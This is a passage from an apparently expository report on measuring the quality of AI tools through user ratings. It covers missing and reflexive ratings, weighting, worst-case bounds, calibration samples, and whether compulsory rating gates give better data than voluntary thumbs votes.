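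The same difficulty arises in a telephone survey that asked 20,184 Italians aged 15 to 64 how likely they were to reach 75. Iannario and Piccolo, in *A Framework for Modelling Ordinal Data in Rating Surveys*, grouped the answers into seven categories and estimated a 19% surplus in the highest, "sure or almost sure". The surplus grew with age. Some people may have said 100% to avoid thinking about the question, but a 64-year-old also has more reason than a 20-year-old to expect to reach 75.

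The analyst also has to choose the shelter category. Iannario and Piccolo (2015), in *A generalized framework for modelling ordinal data*, attribute shelter choices partly to "lazy behaviour" and say that researchers usually know from experience which category attracts these responses. For a rating gate, the obvious choice is the top score, but if some users click 7 to get past the prompt and others click 4, a model with one shelter category will miss one of these groups.

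The model also treats ratings as independent, but one user of an AI tool may supply 100 of them. It can't handle a thumbs vote either, which has only two categories. *The R package CUB*, by Iannario, Piccolo and Simone, specifies a scale with more than three.

A more informative version lets *δ* depend on other recorded data, such as the time from display to click. If the surplus of 7s is large among two-second clicks on long answers and absent among slower ones, reflexive rating becomes the more likely explanation. This evidence comes from the click times and can't be recovered from the distribution of scores alone.

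### Weighting by the chance of being rated

To correct for ratings that users skipped, an analyst can estimate each output's probability of being rated and weight each rating by one divided by that probability. If users rate half the answers of some kind, each of those ratings counts twice.

The invented tutor from the coverage audit stored ratings for 240 of 400 hints on recursion and 500 of 600 on other tasks. If the recursion ratings average 4 and the others 5.5, the unweighted mean is 5.01. Weighting counts each recursion rating 1.67 times and each of the others 1.2 times, which restores the two kinds of task to their true proportions and gives a mean of 4.90.

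This is correct if, within each kind of task, skipping was unrelated to quality. If students reloaded the page mainly after bad recursion hints, and the 160 they skipped deserved an average of 2.5, the true mean is 4.66 and weighting has removed only about a third of the error. *Combining Multiple Imputation and Inverse-Probability Weighting* states more generally that the method works when ratings are missing at random, given what the tool recorded, and the analyst's model of the probabilities is correct.

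Morandi and Viswanathan tested this in a simulation with 10,232 chatbot answers. GPT-4 had already scored every answer, and by those scores 62.5% were good. The researchers hid most of the scores, as if users had skipped them, and tried to recover the 62.5% figure. In one version, the simulated users' likelihood of responding depended only on the topic. In another, dissatisfied users were also up to ten times as likely to respond as satisfied ones.

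| Method | Error when skipping depends on topic | Error when it also depends on quality |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 2.5 points | 36 points |
| Weighting by topic | 0.2 points | 25 points |
| Model with assumed response rates | 12.5 points | 8 points |

Weighting was almost perfect when its assumption held but missed by 25 points when it didn't, and the data alone can't show which case applies. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers on one topic and receives 50 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. Those votes would result if half the answers were good and 10% of all users voted, but also if 80% were good and 6.25% of satisfied users voted compared with 25% of dissatisfied ones.

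The model in the last row distinguishes between such explanations by assuming that roughly 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to. Those values were close to the simulation's, so the test was favourable. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that developers can estimate both values from their counts of thumbs votes. This requires guessing the tool's quality, which the analysis is supposed to find, but they consider a rough guess good enough because the assumptions are loose.

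Those assumptions describe voluntary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. When a rating is compulsory, dissatisfied users may be the ones who reload the page to avoid it, like Farah, the invented user who skipped only bad answers. A model that assumes dissatisfied users respond more often would then move the average further from the truth.

### Worst-case bounds on the Siegen data

An analyst can calculate a range for the true mean without guessing why ratings are missing. Replacing every missing rating with the lowest possible score gives the bottom of the range, and replacing each with the highest gives the top. The true mean must lie in this range, provided the stored ratings are sincere.

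In Siegen, the 1,243 stored ratings add up to about 6,886 points, and 441 texts have no rating. If all 441 deserved a 1, the mean over the 1,684 texts is (6,886 + 441) / 1,684 = 4.35. If all of them deserved a 7, it is (6,886 + 3,087) / 1,684 = 5.92.

The same method can allow for reflexive ratings by treating suspect scores as missing too. If each of the four heavy raters gave more than 100 ratings, at least 404 stored scores are suspect. Treating those 404 as missing leaves 845 texts with an unknown score, and the other 839 scores add up to about 4,237 points.

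| Scores treated as unknown | Share of texts | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 441 unrated texts | 26% | 4.35 | 5.92 |
| 441 unrated texts and 404 ratings from the four students | 50% | 3.02 | 6.03 |

The distance between the bounds is the share of unknown scores times 6, the distance from 1 to 7 on the scale. The upper bound rises slightly in the second row because the four students with 404 ratings must have given some scores below 7, which the calculation replaces with 7s. If the four gave more than 404 ratings, the range is even wider. If they gave 312, which the paper's wording also allows, the range runs from 3.24 to 5.92.

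A range from 3.02 to 6.03 is little help in judging whether students found the feedback good, but it shows how much any single figure depends on assumptions. Even this range depends on the other 47 students' ratings reflecting what they thought. It also covers only these 1,684 texts, so it doesn't account for the chance that another group of students would have reacted differently.

Bounds are even less helpful for comparing two versions of a tool. If both versions had the Siegen tutor's 74% coverage, their recorded averages would have to differ by more than 2.1 points, an improvement few updates achieve, before the analyst could be certain which was better.

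Milder assumptions give narrower ranges. If the unrated texts deserved an average within one point of the rated ones, the mean over all texts is between 5.28 and 5.80. An analyst can also work backwards from a conclusion to the assumption it requires, so that readers can judge whether that assumption is plausible. For the Siegen mean to fall below 5, the unrated texts would have to deserve less than 3.5 on average, about two points below the rated ones.

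### Calibrating against a random sample

The only way to narrow the range without assuming why users skipped or clicked through is to collect better data on some of the outputs. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine a few trusted measurements with many unreliable predictions. For averages, their method is the same as an older technique from survey sampling, the difference estimator. They wrote about predictions from machine learning, but the method assumes nothing about how accurate these are, so stored ratings can take their place:

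1. Give every output a provisional score. This is the stored rating if there is one, and otherwise a value such as the average rating.
2. Draw a random sample from all the outputs shown, including those without a rating.
3. Obtain a careful judgement of each sampled output on the same scale.
4. Subtract each provisional score from the careful one, average the differences and add the result to the mean of all the provisional scores.

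corrected mean = mean of all provisional scores + mean of (careful − provisional) in the sample

In the earlier example, a tool had 1,000 outputs, a recorded mean of 5.50 and a true mean of 4.87. Filling the 260 gaps with 5.5 leaves the mean at 5.50. If careful judgements of 100 random outputs are on average 0.7 points below the provisional scores, the corrected mean is 4.80, within 0.1 of the truth. The analyst doesn't have to find out who clicked without reading or why anyone reloaded the page, because the differences in the sample include the errors from both.

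The margin of error depends mainly on how much the differences vary. For a 95% confidence interval, it is

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / *n* + variance of the provisional scores / *N*)

where *n* is the number of careful judgements and *N* is the number of other outputs. If many of the stored ratings are reflexive, the differences vary so much that the analyst would do better to average the careful judgements and ignore the ratings. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the provisional scores a weight between 0 and 1, which it chooses from the data. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the provisional scores are biased.

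The table shows the margins for 200 careful judgements and 20,000 other outputs, if both kinds of score have a standard deviation of 1.5.

| Correlation between provisional and careful scores | Careful judgements only | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | ±0.21 | ±0.13 | ±0.13 |
| 0.5 | ±0.21 | ±0.21 | ±0.18 |
| 0.3 | ±0.21 | ±0.25 | ±0.20 |

Thousands of poor ratings thus add almost nothing to 200 careful ones. Good ratings reduce the number of careful judgements needed. A margin of ±0.2 requires about 220 careful judgements alone, but only about 90 with the full correction if the ratings have a correlation of 0.8 with those judgements. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the sample size, which require a rough estimate of the correlation, for example from a small pilot. The correction also works for thumbs votes,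 since *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that it is unbiased for yes/no scores.

Calibration fails if the sample isn't random. Sampling only rated outputs gives no information about the skipped ones, and relying on volunteers brings back the selection bias. People may also decline to judge some of the sampled outputs. If 20 of 200 judgements are missing, the analyst can calculate worst-case bounds for those 20, which will give a much narrower range than for the original ratings.

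Cost is the main drawback. Recommender-system researchers also work with biased ratings, because people mostly rate films or products that interest them. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small unbiased set of ratings to correct a large biased one. According to the paper, unbiased ratings are expensive and scarce.

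### Whose careful judgement?

The corrected mean measures whatever the careful judges measure. If experts score the sampled answers for correctness, it estimates how correct the answers are, not the satisfaction users would have reported if they had paid attention. The two can differ. In Siegen, the task that students rated highest had the least complete feedback.

A developer who wants to measure correctness should have experts judge the answers, but only the users who received them can judge satisfaction. The developer could randomly pick a few past answers each user received and ask about them in a short paid session. By then users know whether the answer worked, so their opinion may differ from the one they would have had at the time, and the developer has to decide which opinion matters.

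The Siegen experts' reviews can't serve as a calibration sample for either purpose. They cover three of the 26 tasks, and students rated the feedback on those three at 6.0, compared with 5.54 overall, so the tasks weren't typical. The experts also recorded which faults each text had instead of scoring it from 1 to 7, so there is no expert score to subtract from the students' ratings.

A language model is a poor substitute for the careful judge, because it is worse at spotting errors that it couldn't fix without help. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash preferred the corrected answer in 72.2% of cases where it couldn't fix the error alone, compared with 87.7% where it could. If such a model scored the calibration sample, the errors it missed would distort the corrected mean.

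A model can still supply the provisional scores for unrated outputs, because the careful human judgements will correct its average error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends setting the number of human judgements separately for each type of verdict the model gives. A developer could similarly sample more heavily from outputs that were rated 7 or not rated, where the provisional scores are least reliable. The developer would then weight each group by its share of all outputs.

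### What a report should disclose

Most developers won't collect a calibration sample, but they can publish enough information for readers to judge the ratings. The table lists the information needed and how much of it *Evaluating the Application of Large Language Models to Generate Feedback* provides.

| Information | What readers can do with it | In the Siegen paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs shown and ratings stored | Calculate coverage and worst-case bounds | Yes |
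| What the prompt blocked and how users got round it | Judge why ratings are missing | Yes |
| How often users gave each score | Look for a surplus of top scores | No |
| Ratings per user | See how much a few people matter | Only a remark about four students |
| Exclusion rule, with averages before and after | See how much the result depends on the rule | Both averages, but no exact rule |
| Coverage for each task or version | Check whether comparisons are fair | No |
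| Who made any careful judgements, and of which outputs | Decide whether they can correct the average | Experts, on three tasks |

The paper does better than many because it reports the workaround and both averages, which most of the calculations above require. Its conclusion, however, gives only the adjusted average of 5.05. A fuller summary would also mention the compulsory prompt and give the 74% coverage, the unadjusted average and the worst-case range.

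## Whether forced ratings are better than voluntary ones

Correcting bad ratings always requires extra data or untested assumptions, so a developer would do better to collect good ratings in the first place. Some people think requiring feedback would do this. A customer of Moveworks, which sells AI assistants for the workplace, posted a request titled *Enforce Feedback Completion Before Starting a New Chat* (January 2026) on the company's forum. Employees could open a new chat without giving the previous one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The customer wanted a soft or hard gate to hold them back until they voted, and expected this to produce more complete and reliable data "without significantly impacting user flow".

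The request cites no evidence, but the argument behind it is a serious one. It has three premises:

1. Voluntary ratings give an unrepresentative picture, because of who rates and what they choose to rate.
2. A gate makes everyone answer.
3. People answer as accurately under compulsion as they do freely.

If all three are true, forced ratings describe a tool better than voluntary ones do. The evidence is strong for the first but much weaker for the other two.

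### Who rates voluntarily, and what they rate

Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users found that daily users were more likely than others to have clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People who had used AI tools in depth before ChatGPT were more likely to have written a comment. Both associations were weak (Cramér's V of 0.17 and 0.15, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one), and the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's users. Of 78 respondents who had given no feedback in ChatGPT, about a third hadn't known they could. A compulsory prompt would reach those people, but a more visible feedback button would too.

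The survey didn't measure whether these users also gave unusual scores. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) provides better evidence on that from LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service whose listeners could rate the current song from 1 to 5. In 2006, listeners who clicked a link in the player answered a questionnaire and then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. For 5,400 listeners with at least ten earlier ratings, the researchers compared those ratings with the ones given to the random songs.

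Fours and fives were many times rarer among the random songs than among the self-chosen ones. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024), which reuses the data, describes the ratings of self-chosen songs as almost bimodal, with 1 the most common score and 5 the second most common. For the random songs, scores became less common at each step from 1 to 5. The listeners knew they were selective about which songs they rated. In the questionnaire, 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% said so of songs they hated, but only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about.

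Testing only on voluntary ratings can also lead a team to pick the wrong model. In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) tested several models that predict a listener's ratings. A simple model that ignored why ratings were missing was best at predicting listeners' ratings of songs they had chosen to rate, but two models that accounted for this choice did better on randomly selected songs. The random songs are a closer match for a recommender's job, which is to judge music the listener hasn't rated.

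The gap between the two sets of songs probably overstates the problem for a chatbot. LaunchCast used people's ratings to choose what to play, so listeners mostly heard music they were likely to enjoy, which explains some of the high scores. A chatbot's users asked for all of its answers, rated and unrated, so the two groups can differ only because of which answers people chose to rate.

The direction of the bias also varies. LaunchCast's voluntary ratings had too many high scores, while the deployed language model that Morandi and Viswanathan cite got far too many thumbs-down. On Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers, voluntary ratings are more extreme in both directions. The site requires first-time visitors who have viewed three items, such as salaries, to submit a review before they can see more. In *Incentives can reduce bias in online employer reviews* (2021), Marinescu,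 Klein and colleagues compared these required reviews with voluntary ones in a sample of 188,623. After adjusting for differences between reviewers and between employers, they found that voluntary reviews were 4.3 percentage points more likely to give five stars and 1.4 points more likely to give one. The average differed by only 0.035 stars, but some industries ranked differently. Consulting, for example, ranked above advertising and marketing in the required reviews and below it in the voluntary ones.

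A developer therefore can't correct voluntary ratings by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

### Who gets past the gate without answering

The gate in Siegen did not make everyone answer, as coverage was 74%. The gate in the Moveworks request would also miss some ratings, because it blocks only the next chat. An employee who gets a useless answer may phone the IT desk and not open another chat for weeks. Someone else may keep typing in the old chat to avoid the question, and a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down would then cover several unrelated requests.

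In an experiment by Marinescu and colleagues, everyone who was required to write a review wrote one. The experiment recruited 639 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, for a five-minute study that paid $0.20. Some participants could choose whether to review their main employer, while the rest had to write a review or lose the payment. But they had all come to earn money by answering questions, so the review didn't interrupt another task.

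The LaunchCast listeners were in an even better position to rate everything. They had volunteered for a short task with a known end, they could play a 30-second clip of each song, and they weren't trying to do anything else. The data set Marlin and Zemel describe has exactly ten ratings of randomly chosen songs from each of 5,400 people, though it doesn't show whether others gave up partway.

A student at a rating gate has none of these advantages. Complete and careful ratings are most likely in a study like Yahoo!'s, so its success is weak evidence that a gate in the middle of someone's work would produce them too.

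### Whether people answer as accurately under compulsion

Even the LaunchCast ratings were only partly checked for accuracy. In about 1,700 cases, a participant had already rated the same song while listening to the radio, and the two ratings agreed well. Because participants already knew these songs, the agreement doesn't show that they played the clips of unfamiliar songs before rating them.

Marinescu and colleagues treat the compulsory reviews in their experiment as the closest available measure of what employees really think. By that measure, the voluntary reviews were too negative. But this assumes that forced ratings are more accurate, which is the point in question. Forced ratings on a five-star scale could look more moderate because the requirement brings in people with moderate opinions, or because people in a hurry click a middling score. On Glassdoor, a visitor who only wants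 to see a salary has an incentive to click three stars and move on.

In the final guidelines of their design study, Frik and colleagues recommend that feedback feel "easy, fast, and optional" and advise against making people give it before they can use a feature. They also warn, in one of the criteria they gave to 24 expert reviewers at eBay, that users who can't avoid giving feedback may respond meaninglessly or in ways that harm the product. This is professional judgement, since they never tested requiring feedback before use. The 13 people who tried the prototype received $50 each for an hour-long video call in which they acted out invented problems.

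Those 13 also disagreed about whether answers should be compulsory. Several wondered what eBay would gain from a form with no required fields, and some suggested making the list of reasons mandatory. One said, "Sometimes the word optional means you're off the hook." A couple of others liked being able to leave the details out. People who sincerely favour a compulsory form in an interview may still click through it at work.

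The most direct evidence against equal accuracy is still the Siegen interviews, which show that the premise is false for at least some users.

### How many reflexive ratings a gate can tolerate

Forcing ratings can be justified even if a few are reflexive, because voluntary ratings can be very inaccurate. In Morandi and Viswanathan's example, 34% of votes were positive although an estimated 83% of answers were satisfactory. Dissatisfied users must have been about 9.5 times as likely to vote as satisfied ones to produce that gap.

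Suppose the developer puts a hard gate on the same tool, everyone votes, and reflexive clicks are always thumbs-up. The table shows what each method would record before and after an update that cuts true satisfaction from 83% to 73%.

| Method | Recorded before the update | Recorded after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary votes | 34% | 22% | −12 points |
| Gate, no reflexive clicks | 83% | 73% | −10 points |
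| Gate, half of clicks reflexive | 91.5% | 86.5% | −5 points |
| Gate, all clicks reflexive | 100% | 100% | None |

The last row is closer to the true 83% than the voluntary votes are, even though it contains no information. Closeness to the true average is therefore a poor test of a rating method. A team also needs the figure to change when the tool changes.

The best argument for forced ratings is their larger sample, which can make a drop in quality easier to detect even when half the votes are reflexive clicks that carry no information. If 1% of users vote voluntarily, forcing everyone to vote collects 100 times as many votes, and a 5-point drop in that sample is easier to detect than a 12-point drop in the voluntary one.

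However, this depends on the reflexive share staying the same. Fatigue can hide a decline by raising that share, and in this example a rise from 50% to 69% would be enough. Voluntary votes have a similar weakness. If dissatisfied users became 5.2 times as likely to vote as satisfied users, instead of 9.5 times, the recorded figure would stay at 34%. Which habit is steadier is an empirical question, but users have more reason to change theirs under a gate because they are prompted much more often.

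### Rising scores at an observatory

Readers can learn little from average ratings if they don't know how a tool collected them, as a recent example shows. In *ESOFinder*, Sánchez-Sáez, Reinero and colleagues (2026) describe a chatbot that answers questions about the European Southern Observatory's documentation. In three rounds of testing, they asked users to give each answer up to five stars and to choose a description, such as "Incorrect answer" or "Correct answer, but too verbose".

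| Round | Who rated | Average |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 12 user support astronomers | 3.0 |
| Second version | About 20 data management and operations staff | 3.1 |
| Third version, April–May 2026 | Astronomers, fellows and students across the observatory | 3.84 |

The paper doesn't report that rating was compulsory in any round. It also gives no count of answers or ratings, so readers can't calculate what share of answers were rated. In the third round, people may have rated every answer or only those they chose to rate.

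The scores don't settle this either. The median in the third round was 5, so at least half the ratings were fives, and the others must have averaged less than 2.7. Voluntary ratings often split between high and low like this, but so do sincere ratings of a chatbot that either finds the right page or doesn't.

The chatbot probably did improve. Data management and operations staff rated the third version 4.08 on average, which is a fairer comparison with the 3.1 from the second round, and the share of answers marked incorrect fell. But the questions may have changed, and people tend to ask harder ones in a formal test than in daily work. Sánchez-Sáez and colleagues warn that the change of audience complicates comparisons between rounds.

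Their second question also allows a check on the first. Someone who gives five stars and selects "Incorrect answer" probably didn't read one of the questions. But adding the second question to a hard gate would double the work and give users another reason to rush.

### What the alternatives cost

A developer who distrusts voluntary votes has other choices besides a hard gate.

| Method | Coverage | Main threat to accuracy | Interruption |
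|---|---|---|---|
| Hard gate on every output | High, but incomplete | Reflexive ratings | After every output |
| Prompt with a skip button on every output | Lower than a gate's | Users who skip may differ | After every output, but brief |
| Skippable prompt on a random sample | Low by design | Users who skip may differ | Occasional |
| One question per session | None for single outputs | Unclear which answer the score is about | Once per session |
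| Paid or recruited raters | Whatever the budget allows | Raters may not share users' needs | None for ordinary users |
| Behavioural signals | Almost complete | Ambiguous meaning | None |

Few teams need a rating for every output, so a tool can ask about a random sample instead. Suppose it produces 20,000 answers, asks about 5% of them, and gets 800 replies to its 1,000 requests. If individual scores are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the margin of error is about ±0.1. Rating the other 19,000 answers would reduce that margin, but it is already small compared with the half point that four students added in Siegen. A user who asks for help 100 times would see about five prompts instead of 100.

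The 200 people who didn't reply could still bias the result, but the developer at least knows which 200 answers came in and can look into them. Microsoft suggests that a team could also rotate its requests among groups of users. The timing of requests shouldn't depend on what users do, since a prompt that appears only when a user pauses will miss people who leave in frustration.

Samples are bad at catching rare failures. If 20 of the 20,000 answers are dangerous, the sample will contain one of them on average. A permanent button for reporting problems, which Frik and colleagues recommend alongside the thumbs, is better for catching these failures than any average rating.

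A visible skip button lets hurried users answer honestly. In the German student experiment, a visible option to decline was associated with less admitted dishonesty. For this to work in an AI tool, skipping must take no more effort than clicking the top score. If the skip option were a small grey link beside seven large buttons, hurried users would go back to clicking 7.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, sometimes asks users a single question, "How is Claude doing this session?", and lets them choose "Dismiss". Anthropic's documentation counts "Dismiss" as a recorded response. Even this mild prompt annoys people. After jmward01 shared *Please stop asking me to provide feedback*, a complaint from the tool's issue tracker, on the forum Hacker News, one commenter objected to "interrupting someone's workflow with frequent unsolicited nagging requests". The blog post *Disable “How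 is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code* explains how to turn the survey off with a setting.

Anthropic's *Changelog* records that administrators of business accounts can set how often the survey appears. It gives no reason for the option, so we don't know whether complaints prompted it. Both settings relieve users, but they also change who answers. People who switch the survey off leave the sample for good, and they are probably more impatient than those who stay. A developer should count them as non-respondents.

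In the Mechanical Turk experiment, Marinescu and colleagues offered extra payment for a review to some of the participants who were free not to write one. A bonus of $0.15, or 75% of the study's fee, brought in more reviews and made them less biased. So did asking people to consider how their review would help others, which costs nothing. But incentives don't always work. The same paper cites a study of an American retailer that began giving loyalty points worth 50 cents per review and saw no significant change in the distribution of scores.

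Developers can instead pay outsiders to rate saved outputs, which suits a calibration sample for correctness better than one for satisfaction.

Behavioural signals such as edits, retries and test results can be collected without interrupting users. Each signal is ambiguous, but a jump in repeated questions after an update is a good reason to investigate.

On present evidence, the best default is to show a skippable rating prompt on a random sample of outputs and keep a voluntary rating button on all the others. Random sampling avoids most of the selection problem in voluntary ratings, and letting users skip the prompt removes the main reason for reflexive clicks. A compulsory prompt is easier to defend in a short trial with recruited testers who know beforehand that they will have to rate every answer, because their situation resembles that of the LaunchCast volunteers.

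### An experiment that would settle the question

None of the studies above compared forced and voluntary ratings of AI outputs with an independent measure of quality. An AI company or a large university course could do so by randomly assigning users to three groups. One group would have to rate every output before continuing, another would see the same prompt with a skip button, and the third would have a rating scale that they could ignore. The wording, the scale and its position on the page should be identical in all three groups, because a comparison of compulsory stars with voluntary thumbs could not separate the effect of compulsion from the effect of the format.

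The researchers would then draw a random sample of outputs from each group, including unrated ones, and have each one judged carefully. As with a calibration sample, the users themselves should judge satisfaction and experts should judge correctness. The experts shouldn't know which group an output came from. Each group needs its own sample because the compulsory prompt may change how people use the tool. Users who dislike the prompt may use the tool only for hard problems, and the answers they get would then be worse for reasons unrelated to rating.

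A language model could replace the judges, but it can miss errors, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found, and it may favour feedback that a model wrote. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. A model acting as rater scored the model-written feedback higher than human raters did, and the assistants' feedback lower.

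This kind of generosity could reverse the experiment's result. Suppose the outputs deserve an average rating of 5.0, forced ratings average 5.4 and voluntary ratings average 4.8. The voluntary ratings are closer, but if a lenient model scores the outputs at 5.4, the forced ratings will appear perfectly accurate.

The experiment should also test whether each method can detect a real difference in quality. Within each group, half the users could get the current version of the tool and half an older version that careful judges have already rated worse. A method that produces the same score for both versions has failed, even if its average is accurate. This part needs no planted errors, since every user gets a version that the developer once considered good enough to release.

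Two further precautions follow from the survey experiments. The researchers should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including those who quit. Otherwise, a gate could look better than it is because its critics had left. They should also run the trial for months, since a one-week test would miss most of the fatigue. Classmates will talk to each other about the prompts, and a student who learns that others can skip the question may resent the gate more than one who thinks it applies to everybody. Assigning whole classes to each method would prevent this but require many more students.

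Even without that complication, the trial has to be fairly large. Suppose the gap between stored and careful scores has a standard deviation of 1 point across users. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between two methods, researchers would need about 175 users per group who leave at least one rating. They would have to recruit several times as many people for the voluntary group, because most of its members may never rate anything. If the 51 students in Siegen had been split evenly into three groups, the comparison could have reliably detected only a difference of about a full point.
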